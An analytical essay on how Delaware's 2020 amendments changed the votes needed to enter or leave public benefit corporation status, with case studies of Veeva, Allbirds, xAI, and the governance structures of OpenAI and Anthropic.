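Veeva Systems, which sells cloud software to drug makers and other life sciences companies, was the first listed company to convert to a PBC (Veeva Systems, *Veeva Becomes First Public Company to Convert to a Public Benefit Corporation*, 2021). In September 2020, two months after the governor signed House Bill 341, its board formed a committee to explore the change and asked stockholders for their views, according to Wilson Sonsini, which advised the company. Stockholders voted on 13 January 2021, and the conversion was due to take effect on 1 February.

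Stockholders cast 255,688,843 votes in favor and 2,838,402 against, with 54,862 abstentions, according to Veeva Systems' *Form 8-K* (2021). Veeva had 136,371,279 Class A shares with one vote each and 15,094,151 Class B shares with ten votes each, for a total of 287,312,789 votes. The proposal therefore won 89.0% of the outstanding votes, and the 99% in Veeva's announcement is its share of the votes cast. The proposal needed a majority of the outstanding votes, about 143.7 million, and would have needed about 191.5 million under the two-thirds rule.

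The proposal would have failed under the original 2013 rule, which required approval from 90% of each class. The two classes together fell short of 90%, so at least one of them must have fallen short.

Peter Gassner, Veeva's founder and chief executive, held about 46% of the votes. With his support, the proposal needed only 7.5% of the other stockholders' votes; it would have needed about 38% under the two-thirds rule. If Gassner voted in favor, as Veeva expected, the holders of almost 80% of the other votes did too.

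At the same meeting, Veeva asked stockholders to end its staggered board. Its charter required two-thirds of the outstanding votes for that change, and the proposal won 89.9%. Since the board was already seeking one two-thirds vote, it would probably have been willing to seek another.

Cooley PubCo (2021) concluded that Veeva had not needed any of the 2020 amendments. That is right about the vote and about appraisal, because listed companies had not faced appraisal claims for this kind of charter amendment since 2015. But the amendments also gave directors more protection, and Veeva's board formed its committee only after that protection became law. Veeva Systems' *Proxy Statement* (2020) describes these protections, which may have made the board more comfortable with becoming a PBC.

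Veeva told stockholders that PBC status would reassure customers who might depend on its software for decades, help it recruit employees and appeal to investors interested in sustainability. Its stated public benefit is to help make the industries it serves "more productive" and to create high-quality jobs. The company also wrote that it did not expect the balancing requirement to make it sacrifice stockholder value over the long term.

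They did accept one real risk. Veeva Systems warned that its board might now turn down the highest bid for the company.

Leaving PBC status could be as easy as joining. Veeva added the public benefit to its charter's statement of purpose, which a majority could amend, and its summary of the changes did not mention a higher vote for removing it. In practice, though, Gassner's shares made it hard to leave without his support. If turnout had been the same in a later vote, the other stockholders would have cast about 44% of the outstanding votes, too few to approve an exit even if all of them had supported it.

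### Requests to convert at other companies

According to Faegre Drinker, 15 listed companies held votes in 2021 on stockholder proposals to become benefit corporations, and none of them had received such a proposal in 2020. Twelve of the 15 had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on serving all stakeholders.

The jump from none to 15 proposals largely reflects a campaign by The Shareholder Commons rather than a response to the 2020 amendments. The organization, which had welcomed the Delaware bill, helped the stockholders who made the proposals. The Business Roundtable signatories were natural targets after their public promise.

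These proposals were also only requests. Even one with majority support would not have turned a Delaware company into a PBC unless the board then proposed a charter amendment and held a second vote.

Lawyers also noticed more interest from companies. Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022) described a "dramatic shift in practice" over the previous two years. The amendments, the pandemic, the boom in new listings and Veeva's example all fell within that period, and any of them could have contributed.

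### Whether new PBCs made it harder to leave

Most listed PBCs have not replaced the old two-thirds rule with a requirement of their own. Dammann read the charters of all 19 and found that only four required a supermajority vote to give up PBC status.

The other 15 companies almost certainly knew about the option, because 13 of them required a supermajority to change other parts of their charters. Some may have wanted to be able to drop PBC status easily. Others may have relied on lawyers who knew little about PBCs. Most of the law firms that took these companies public had handled only one PBC listing, and Dammann found that firms with more experience were more likely to include terms that strengthened the company's commitment. However, founders who cared more about their mission may also have sought out more experienced lawyers.

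Nine of the 19 companies had shares with unequal voting rights, which usually keep control with founders and other insiders. Two of the nine also had the supermajority requirement, and eight of the 19 had neither protection.

To see whether PBCs differed from other companies, Dammann matched each one with 20 conventional Delaware corporations that had similar total assets and had been listed for the same number of years. Two PBCs lacked the necessary financial data, so the comparison covered 17 PBCs and 340 conventional corporations.

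The PBCs' charters restricted stockholder lawsuits about as much as the other companies' charters did. They were also not significantly more likely, in the statistical sense, to shield directors from stockholder pressure, for example with a staggered board. The study included only 17 PBCs, so it could easily have missed a modest difference, but it found no sign that PBCs had generally rewritten their charters to defend their missions.

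Dammann is more optimistic overall. Twelve of the 19 companies had B Lab certification, either directly or through a subsidiary. Sixteen had at least one way of signaling their commitment, whether certification, unequal votes or supermajority requirements. Dammann argues that PBCs are still experimenting and that legislators should wait before tightening the rules.

That total combines very different kinds of protection. Certification cannot stop stockholders from changing the charter, and shares with extra votes protect PBC status only if their holders vote to keep it. Allbirds had such shares, and their holders helped end its PBC status.

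### Allbirds' vote to leave

Allbirds made wool sneakers and named environmental conservation as its public benefit. It went public at a valuation of more than $4 billion, but four years later it agreed to sell its brand and other assets for about $39 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds to Wind Down After Selling Assets for Just $39 Million* (2026).

In its *Proxy Statement* (2026), Allbirds told stockholders that instead of dissolving after the sale, it wanted to buy computer chips for artificial intelligence and lease them to customers. It had arranged to sell up to $50 million in notes convertible into stock and had signed a three-year lease worth about $2.75 million. The board proposed becoming a conventional corporation because the new business would be "less focused on" environmental conservation. It also considered how PBC status might affect the company's ability to raise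 money.

On 3 June 2026, stockholders cast 26,898,660 votes for the change and 28,038 against, with 8,315 abstentions, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026). The votes in favor made up 85.1% of the company's 31,624,606 outstanding votes. By July the company had changed its name to Smartbird (Smartbird, *Form 8-K*, 2026).

| Vote | Votes in favor | All outstanding votes | Share in favor | Enough under the two-thirds rule? |
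|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veeva becomes a PBC, January 2021 | 255,688,843 | 287,312,789 | 89.0% | Yes |
| Allbirds stops being a PBC, June 2026 | 26,898,660 | 31,624,606 | 85.1% | Yes |

The 2020 amendments change the outcome of a vote only when more than half but less than two-thirds of the outstanding votes are in favor. Neither result was close to that range.

Allbirds told stockholders that its charter amendment required 66⅔% of the outstanding votes, a threshold they easily met. Delaware law no longer required a two-thirds vote, so the requirement presumably came from the company's own charter. If so, Allbirds had a supermajority requirement that most listed PBCs lack.

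Allbirds' Class B shares carried ten votes each, which gave them 80% of the votes although they made up only 29% of the company's shares. Their holders could have reached two-thirds on their own, even if every Class A stockholder had voted against dropping PBC status.

The lock also did not cover the sale of the shoe business, which needed only a majority. Stockholders voted on the sale and the charter amendment separately, and neither depended on the other, so Allbirds could have sold the shoe business even if the amendment had failed. It would then have leased out computer chips as a PBC that still had a duty to promote environmental conservation.

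Allbirds is a poor test of whether easier exits lead healthy companies to abandon their missions, because its original business was losing money and the company was selling it. A better test would be a profitable PBC that kept the same business but dropped its public benefit to increase returns.

Etsy's plan to become a PBC ended under investor pressure in 2017. The company had not yet converted, so it needed no exit vote, and a count of exit votes would miss companies like it.

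### xAI's exit in Nevada

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its benefit corporation status in Nevada. Peterson first reported in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* that the company had organized there as a for-profit benefit corporation. Its purpose was to have a material positive impact on society and the environment. Nevada law required an outside assessment of xAI's compliance every year and a public report, according to The Decoder, while Delaware requires neither.

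xAI adopted the status in 2023 and dropped it in May 2024, according to records at Nevada's secretary of state that CNBC reported on and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarized. The change became public at least a year later, after a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found the filings. It accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it.

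Even a lawyer for Musk seems to have missed the change. The lawyer's May 2025 court filings against OpenAI still described xAI as a public benefit corporation, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report. According to the same summary, xAI never published the impact reports that people expect from such a company. xAI had the status for less than a year and a half, so it may have owed only one report.

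Delaware's 2020 amendments did not apply to xAI, which was a Nevada benefit corporation. When Delaware adopted them, almost every other state with a benefit corporation law required a two-thirds vote to give up that status, so xAI probably needed at least that much support. The public record of its exit does not include a vote count. If Nevada did require two-thirds, the requirement did not keep xAI a benefit corporation or bring the decision to public attention.

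A private Delaware PBC could drop its status just as quietly, by written consent of its stockholders and a filing with the state. It would have to notify stockholders who had not consented, but not customers or employees without shares. Allbirds' exit was easy to follow because a listed company must publish its proposals and voting results.

### When one holder controls the votes

A two-thirds vote requirement cannot stop a founder who already holds two-thirds of the votes. Allbirds' requirement could not stop its Class B stockholders for this reason, and Delaware's old rule had the same limit.

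A founder who supports the mission may not need a supermajority rule. At Veeva, Gassner's 46% of the vote would probably have blocked an exit from PBC status even under a simple majority rule.

The founder's support may not last, because founders can sell their shares, die or change their minds, and a company's prospects can change, as Allbirds' did. Employees at such a company who want a lasting commitment would be better protected by a consent right held by an independent party.

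### Why the data cannot isolate the effect of the amendments

It is hard to measure the amendments' effect by comparing the number of PBCs before and after July 2020. Laureate, Lemonade and Vital Farms were still the only listed PBCs that October, so there is almost no earlier data on listed companies to use as a baseline. There are also no reliable counts of private PBCs for the period after the amendments.

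Researchers could also compare Delaware with states that kept the two-thirds vote. If PBCs had grown much faster in Delaware, that would suggest the lower vote had helped. But every listed PBC that Dammann found was a Delaware corporation, so other states offer no comparison group. Private benefit corporations in those states might provide one if the states counted them separately.

Even a good count would not separate the effect of the lower vote requirement from the effects of the bill's other changes. Companies that were PBCs from the start and later went public never needed a vote to convert, so their listings are not evidence of the lower entry threshold's effect. Their charters also do not record whether the easier exit influenced their founders.

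Votes on conversions and exits are more direct evidence of the amendments' effect. A proposal that passed with 60% of the outstanding votes, for example, would have failed before July 2020 unless the board had found more support. Neither Veeva nor Allbirds is such a case.

The amendments may have made some votes possible even where support was high enough to meet the old threshold, because boards rarely propose charter changes that they expect to lose. Before 2020, a board that expected 60% support would probably not have called a vote, and the proposal would have left no public record. After 2020, the same board might have called the vote and won 75%, because some undecided stockholders followed its recommendation.

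## OpenAI: which votes could end its PBC status

OpenAI Group PBC cannot amend its charter to change or delete its stated public benefit unless the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, agrees in writing. The Foundation owned 26% of the company in October 2025, too little to guarantee a veto even under the two-thirds rule that Delaware repealed in 2020. Its veto comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and lasts only as long as the Foundation keeps them.

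### How the Foundation controls the company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes, and OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The reorganization removed the profit cap and took effect on 28 October 2025.

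The Foundation and the PBC share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. The PBC's charter names this mission as its public benefit.

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Those figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) puts its value at $852 billion by June 2026. OpenAI had not published new percentages by then, but any shares it had issued since the closing would have reduced the existing holders' stakes. The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold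 after 15 years.

The Foundation has a majority of the votes in elections of directors as long as it owns one Class N share, according to Fried and Reiter's analysis of OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). Even if the company sold enough stock to cut the Foundation's stake to 5%, the Foundation would still choose the whole board.

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but it shares the power to remove them. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. The company's board had seven voting members in June 2026, so these holders could remove two. If each share carries one vote, they would need Microsoft's support, because the holders other than Microsoft and the Foundation had only 47% of the company at the closing, and two-thirds of the non-Foundation stock was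 just over 49% of the company. The Foundation could then fill the two seats with people who shared the removed directors' views, so investors can use this power to pressure the board but not to take it over.

### What needs Class N consent

In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) that quotes the main Class N terms. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action:

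| Action that needs Class N consent | How it affects an exit |
|---|---|
| Amending the company's corporate governance guidelines | No direct effect |
| Amending any part of Article III of the charter, which contains the public benefit | Covers any amendment that changes or deletes the mission |
| Agreeing to or completing a "Deemed Liquidation Event", or selling material assets | Covers a sale of the business to a conventional corporation, and probably most sales of the whole company |
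| Issuing more Class N shares | Keeps the company from giving someone else a say in the veto |
| Issuing or creating other stock that can vote for directors, with exceptions for some Class B common stock | Protects the Foundation's control of the board |
| Changing the charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately | Protects the veto itself, including in a merger |

The list includes a change of mission but not an end to PBC status. This matters little for an ordinary exit, because OpenAI would have to delete its public benefit from Article III, and the Foundation must approve any move to "amend any provision" of that article. The same wording also covers subtler changes, such as replacing the mission with a vaguer one while remaining a PBC.

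The Foundation would have a weaker veto if it had to rely on the last item in the table. That clause applies only when a change would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the Class N holder's rights, and investors could argue that ending PBC status affects all stockholders equally.

That argument could matter in a merger. Suppose OpenAI Group merged with a newly created conventional corporation, and every holder received the same stake in the combined company. The Foundation would keep a Class N share and its power to appoint directors, but the new charter would not mention the mission. Nobody would have sold the company, so the merger might not count as a Deemed Liquidation Event, which usually means a sale or a merger in which the old owners lose control. Among the six items as the memorandum quotes them, only the clause on disproportionate harm expressly mentions mergers.

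The Foundation alone had the right to veto changes to Article III, so it could reasonably reply that the merger would harm it more than anyone else by leaving it with nothing to veto. A court would still have to accept that reasoning. The memorandum quotes only parts of the charter and refers to other "definitive documents" for the details, so the full wording may already settle the question. The Foundation can also defend itself more simply by replacing the board, which must approve a merger.

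### How an exit would proceed

Suppose an investor offered OpenAI Group a large sum in 2027 on the condition that it become a conventional corporation.

The company's board would have to propose the charter amendment. The balancing requirement would normally govern the directors' decision, but under an unusual instruction in Article III, quoted by Fried and Reiter, directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. Because deleting the article would also delete this instruction, a stockholder could argue that the exit was itself a safety issue, and that the directors could count the investor's money only as far as it served the mission. No court has ruled on that argument.

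The Foundation would then decide whether to consent. Its directors owe their duties to the mission and the public, not to the PBC's investors. Before consenting, the Foundation would have to give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice.

The stockholders would also vote. If the default vote applied, each share had one vote and ownership stakes were unchanged since the closing, the Foundation and Microsoft could approve the amendment with their combined 53%.

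The board could stop this process by refusing to propose the amendment, and the Foundation could stop it by withholding consent. No other stockholder could stop it alone. Neither Microsoft's 27% nor the combined 47% held by employees and other investors would be enough on its own to defeat the amendment in the stockholder vote.

### What investors could do without the Class N terms

Without these terms, OpenAI would roughly resemble the company proposed in its December 2024 plan. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority stockholder, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI employees and nonprofit advocates who had opposed the plan.

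Without special rights, the Foundation could not have used its 26% of the votes to stop a large enough group of other stockholders from ending OpenAI's PBC status. Holders of the other 74% could have elected a board that favored an exit. They could then have approved the amendment with just over 50% of the outstanding stock, or about 68% of the stock outside the Foundation. Microsoft would have needed support from investors and employees holding about half of the remaining stock.

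The old two-thirds rule would have made it much harder for investors to end OpenAI's PBC status over the Foundation's opposition. They would have needed the votes of about 90% of the stock the Foundation doesn't own, and the Foundation could have blocked them with support from holders of just over 7.3% of the company.

| Rule, applied to the October 2025 stakes | Can the Foundation block an exit alone? | Can other holders approve one without the Foundation? | Can the Foundation and Microsoft approve one together? |
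|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds vote, as before July 2020 | No | Yes, with about 90% of their stock | No |
| Majority vote alone | No | Yes, with about 68% of their stock | Yes |
| Majority vote plus Class N consent | Yes | No | Yes |

The table assumes one vote per share, full turnout and no separate vote for any other class.

Class N gives the Foundation much more power to stop an exit than the old rule would have, but it restrains the Foundation less, as the last column shows. If the Foundation and Microsoft both wanted an exit, the old rule would have required them to get the votes of almost another 14% of the stock. Under the current terms, employees or investors who joined OpenAI because of its mission could not stop them.

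### What the attorneys general can do

The 21-day notice covers a change of control of the PBC, any change to the mission in its charter, and any charter amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce its Class N rights. The notice does not count as filed unless it includes all the material facts. The California Attorney General can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

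The memorandum does not require the Attorney General to approve an exit, but the notice period gives the office time to object or go to court before the Foundation consents. The Delaware Department of Justice also secured advance notice of significant governance changes.

The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. However, its main promises about control apply only while the Foundation holds Class N stock, and under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock. An exit could therefore begin with the Foundation surrendering its Class N stock, which would end the consent rights. A majority of the stockholders could later delete the mission.

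Surrendering the Class N stock would not necessarily require a charter amendment, so the part of the notice rule that covers amendments might not apply. The surrender would probably count as a change of control, because the Foundation would lose its power to choose the board. The rule would be clearer if it listed the surrender of Class N stock as an event that requires notice.

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and does not provide that one would undo the reorganization. The San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute. The California Attorney General could ask the court to enforce the memorandum and has also reserved the office's other legal powers, including its supervision of charities. Fried and Reiter think the attorneys general could halt the new structure if OpenAI broke its commitments, but a court might hesitate to unwind a structure that has been operating for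 more than a year. An order to stop an exit before it took effect would be easier to obtain.

This oversight partly fills a gap in the PBC rules, which allow only stockholders to enforce the balancing requirement. Delaware's Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Foundation's beneficiaries are all of humanity. The Attorney General could therefore sue the Foundation's directors for consenting to an exit that violated the mission, even if no stockholder objected. The office has no similar role at a PBC without a nonprofit parent.

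Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it money early on, sued in federal court to undo its conversion to a for-profit business. The judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late, as O'Brien reported.

### A stock market listing

On the day of the reorganization, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a listing "the most likely path" for the company because of its need for capital (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for one. By September, Altman had pushed the listing back to 2027, saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026).

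EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September, OpenAI had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected. Selling $20 billion of new stock at the $1.25 trillion valuation would reduce a 26% stake by less than half a percentage point.

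A listing would not by itself weaken the Class N terms. The Foundation would probably have to approve the listing, because the company needs Class N consent to issue most kinds of stock that can vote for directors. But companies often rewrite their charters before they list, and investors who disliked the Foundation's veto could ask OpenAI to narrow or remove it then. The Foundation would have to agree to any such change and give California 21 days' notice.

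If the terms survived the listing, stockholders would need to own only $2 million of stock to bring a balancing suit over a proposed exit, instead of $25 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

### Whether the Foundation would use its veto

On paper, these terms go further than the repealed two-thirds vote. One holder can block a change of mission no matter how few shares it owns, and new investors cannot dilute that power. The terms also cover sales of material assets, which the old rule did not. Not For Private Gain still argues that the reorganization is contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but it describes the Foundation's approval rights as robust protection for its other powers.

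The group's main doubt is about the people who hold those rights. OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors in June 2026, and all except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, were also directors of the PBC. The same seven people could therefore propose an exit as PBC directors and then consent to it as Foundation directors. Not For Private Gain wrote that if they were loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* made a similar point and added that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

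OpenAI promised the attorneys general that by 28 October 2026, a year after the reorganization, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI did not name that person in its June list. If one of the eight directors took the role, six would still serve on both boards. If the Foundation's board decides by majority vote, the two directors who serve only on that board could question an exit but not block it.

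Some of the other directors may have business reasons to favor the PBC. Research by two watchdog groups, cited in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, found that Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its growth. OpenAI counts all three as independent. Under the California memorandum, the PBC's own board decides whether a director's other interests could compromise their judgment.

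The Foundation also has financial reasons to consent. If an exit raised the value of its original $130 billion stake by 10%, the Foundation would have another $13 billion for its charitable work, and its directors could argue that this served the mission. They already accepted a similar trade in the 2025 reorganization, when the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' cap and received the 26% stake and the warrant. If the PBC offered the Foundation extra shares in return for dropping the mission, Delaware's rules on deals with controlling stockholders would probably apply, because the other stockholders would not receive the same benefit.

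Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the Foundation directors' legal duty to the mission partly makes up for the overlap between the two boards, since the attorneys general can enforce it. The memorandum also requires directors who serve on both to take annual training on their duties. The training seems unlikely to change many votes, but the legal duty could, because a Foundation director who approved an exit from PBC status to please investors would risk a lawsuit from two state governments.

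The nonprofit's directors defied investors in November 2023 by firing Altman, but agreed to bring him back five days later, after investors pressed them and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. All but one of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The current directors have the same formal independence from investors, but the episode showed that it can be hard to exercise.

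The overlap matters most if OpenAI's own leaders want to give up PBC status. If outside investors want to and management does not, directors loyal to management have a strong reason to use the veto. Not For Private Gain noted that a Foundation board loyal to the PBC would mainly strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft. The Class N terms are therefore a strong defense against the investors whom the 2020 amendments made more powerful, but a much weaker one against a joint decision by OpenAI's directors and management.

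## Anthropic: which votes could end its PBC status

Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder decisions. Under the default rule, that share alone could approve an end to the company's PBC status. But the board must first propose the change, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors.

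### The stated public benefit before the listing

Anthropic's founders believed that the company could lead on AI safety only if it also led in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They chose the PBC form as a first step toward a legal structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit. Anthropic's earliest charter dates from 2021, so Delaware's old two-thirds rule never applied to it.

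Anthropic has already changed its stated public benefit once. In its 2021 charter, it promised to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). It later replaced that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity" and kept this purpose when it listed its shares in November 2026.

Neither version sets a target that a court could easily measure. The newer one drops the reference to cultural and social improvement and puts more weight on the distant future, which might help directors defend delaying a profitable product. Anthropic remained a PBC throughout. Unless its charter required more, it needed only a board resolution and approval by a majority of the outstanding stock to make the change.

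### What the 75% and 85% thresholds protected

Anthropic's charter from before the listing set much higher thresholds for changing the Trust's powers. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and published its terms in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. According to AI Lab Watch, stockholders could approve a change in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

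| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| One combined vote | 75% of the voting power | 85% of the voting power |

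Startup investors usually buy preferred stock, and Series A was an early round of it. The combined vote excluded nonvoting stock and the Trust's own shares.

The date the higher thresholds took effect depended on fundraising. The Trust's powers grew in stages. A commenter on *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a copy of the same post, worked out that the last stage began eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. That stage began in November 2024, and the higher thresholds followed a year later.

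At least 75% of the directors also had to agree, which meant four votes on what was then a five-seat board. Once the Trust could elect three of the five directors, amending its powers required the support of at least two directors it had chosen.

By AI Lab Watch's reading, these thresholds covered only the terms of the Trust's special stock and the charter's article on amendments. They did not cover Article III, which stated the public benefit. A majority of the voting stock could therefore have deleted that statement, as long as the board proposed the change and no other agreement gave particular investors a say. AI Lab Watch's post was not written by a corporate lawyer, and it warned that a hidden loophole might have escaped notice.

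The charter thus protected the Trust more strongly than the public benefit the Trust was meant to guard. The Trust's directors could refuse to propose an exit from PBC status, but the charter did not protect the public benefit from the Trust's own choices. If the trustees elected directors who favored an exit, stockholders who opposed it needed half of the votes to be sure of blocking it.

It is also unclear whether stockholders could change the Trust's powers over its objection. Anthropic had said they could do so without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed. But *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found no such override in the company's charter as amended in September 2026. That charter let the company convert the Trust's special stock into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes.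 Any override would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

### The five classes of stock after the listing

For the listing, Anthropic created new classes of stock and divided control between the Trust and the co-founders. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the federal securities regulator on 26 October, sets out the main voting terms.

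| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
| F | A limited liability company, the Founder LLC, that belongs to the co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |
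| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, but does not vote on general matters |

Classes F and T consist of one share each. Classes E, F and T carry no right to profits, so the co-founders' financial interest comes from their Class A stock. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

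Anthropic's Class N stock mostly keeps large partners from voting, unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives OpenAI's nonprofit parent a veto over changes to the mission. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund owns about 5% of the company, as Lichtenberg reported, but it holds Class N stock and so could not vote against ending the company's PBC status.

Anthropic had asked its existing stockholders to approve the co-founders' special share before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. New investors could read about the share before they bought, and Anthropic warned them in the S-1 that Class A holders generally could not affect the result of any stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

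### How the co-founders could approve an exit

Suppose a lender offers Anthropic $50 billion for new data centers on the condition that it become a conventional corporation, and the board proposes the charter amendment. By default, the amendment needs a majority of the outstanding voting power. The Founder LLC has 50.1%, so it can approve the amendment even if every public investor votes against it. Issuing more Class A stock would not change this, because the Class F share would keep its percentage of the vote.

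Under the rule that Delaware repealed in 2020, the amendment would have needed two-thirds of the voting power, or 66.7%. The Founder LLC would have been 16.6 points short, so it would also have needed about a third of the Class A votes, which make up 49.9% of the total.

Many stockholders do not vote, so the amendment would have needed a higher percentage of the Class A votes cast than of those outstanding. If holders cast only 70% of the Class A votes, it would have needed 47% of those cast. At a turnout of 60%, it would have needed 55%.

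The co-founders would have started with some of these votes, because they hold a combined 1.7 billion Class A shares, about a tenth of the company. Those shares give them roughly 5 more percentage points of the total vote, and possibly more because Class N shares do not vote. They would then have needed about a quarter of the Class A votes they did not already own. The old rule would have given public investors meaningful influence over an exit, but they probably could not have blocked one unless they were nearly united.

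Delaware's original exit rule would have been far stricter, because it required two-thirds of every class of stock, voting or nonvoting, to approve an exit. At Anthropic, all five classes would have had to approve. The Trust could have blocked an exit with its single share, and the employees, the public investors and the business partners could each have blocked one too.

| Exit rule applied to Anthropic's stock | Votes needed once the board proposes an exit | Can the Founder LLC approve it alone? |
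|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | Two-thirds of each of the five classes | No |
| 2015 to 2020 | Two-thirds of the voting power | No, it needs another 16.6 points |
| Since July 2020 | A majority of the voting power | Yes |

The last row assumes that the charter contains no special term for the public benefit. Such a term could change the answer. For example, if the limited matters on which Class E votes included changes to the stated public benefit, the co-founders would also need the employees' votes. The Trust has no general vote, so it could block an exit as a stockholder only if it had an express consent right.

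A court would probably reject a claim by the Trust to a class vote on deleting the public benefit. The DGCL requires a class vote when an amendment adversely changes the special rights of a class, but this amendment would change the company's purpose and leave intact the Trust's right, as holder of the Class T share, to choose directors. Amazon and Google would face the same difficulty if they claimed a class vote for their Class N stock.

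The same 50.1% could approve a subtler change, such as deleting the word "responsible" from the stated public benefit while keeping PBC status.

### The Trust's directors

At most companies, a holder with 50.1% of the vote could replace directors who refused to propose an exit. The Founder LLC cannot do this at Anthropic, because it votes only for the directors the Trust does not choose. If the Trust fills all its seats and the directors it elects all oppose an exit, they can stop it before it reaches the stockholders.

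An exit therefore normally needs the support of both the co-founders and the Trust's directors. The directors can block a proposal before it reaches a vote, and the co-founders can defeat it through the Founder LLC's vote.

The Trust's protection is less direct than the OpenAI Foundation's veto because the trustees must rely on the directors they elect. Those directors have their own legal duties, including the balancing requirement, and do not have to follow the trustees' instructions. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

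The trustees can still remove a director who disappoints them. If the board called a stockholder meeting to vote on giving up PBC status, the trustees would have at least the notice period to install new directors, who could withdraw the proposal before the vote. The trustees would have much less time if the charter allowed the Founder LLC to act by written consent, because the board could then adopt its resolution and file the amendment on the same day.

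An empty seat can also weaken the Trust's position. In early October 2026, four of the board's seven seats belonged to the Trust, which had left one vacant since a director resigned in May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders. As loops pointed out, the charter at the time gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, an extra vote to break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

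Amodei and the two other directors chosen by stockholders could therefore have proposed an exit that all three of the Trust's directors opposed. The Trust's directors might have prevented a vote by staying away, since a quorum normally requires four of the seven directors, but this is much weaker protection than a majority. If the listed company kept the tie-break rule, the Trust needs to fill its seats promptly to keep its veto.

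Selling the company would raise a similar problem. Anthropic's pre-listing charter required it to give the Trust five days' notice before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the voting power. The trustees could have used that time to have their directors intervene. At OpenAI, California's Attorney General gets at least 21 days' notice.

### Whether the co-founders can overrule the Trust

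The co-founders might be able to remove the Trust as an obstacle and then end PBC status. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees would vote their Class E stock, which, according to Popular AI, carries votes on specified protections.

This would give the employees a more useful power than a few extra ordinary votes, because the co-founders already have enough of those to approve an exit. If the directors refused to propose one, the co-founders would need the employees' cooperation to get past them. An employee who joined Anthropic because of its mission could oppose the change without owning a large financial stake.

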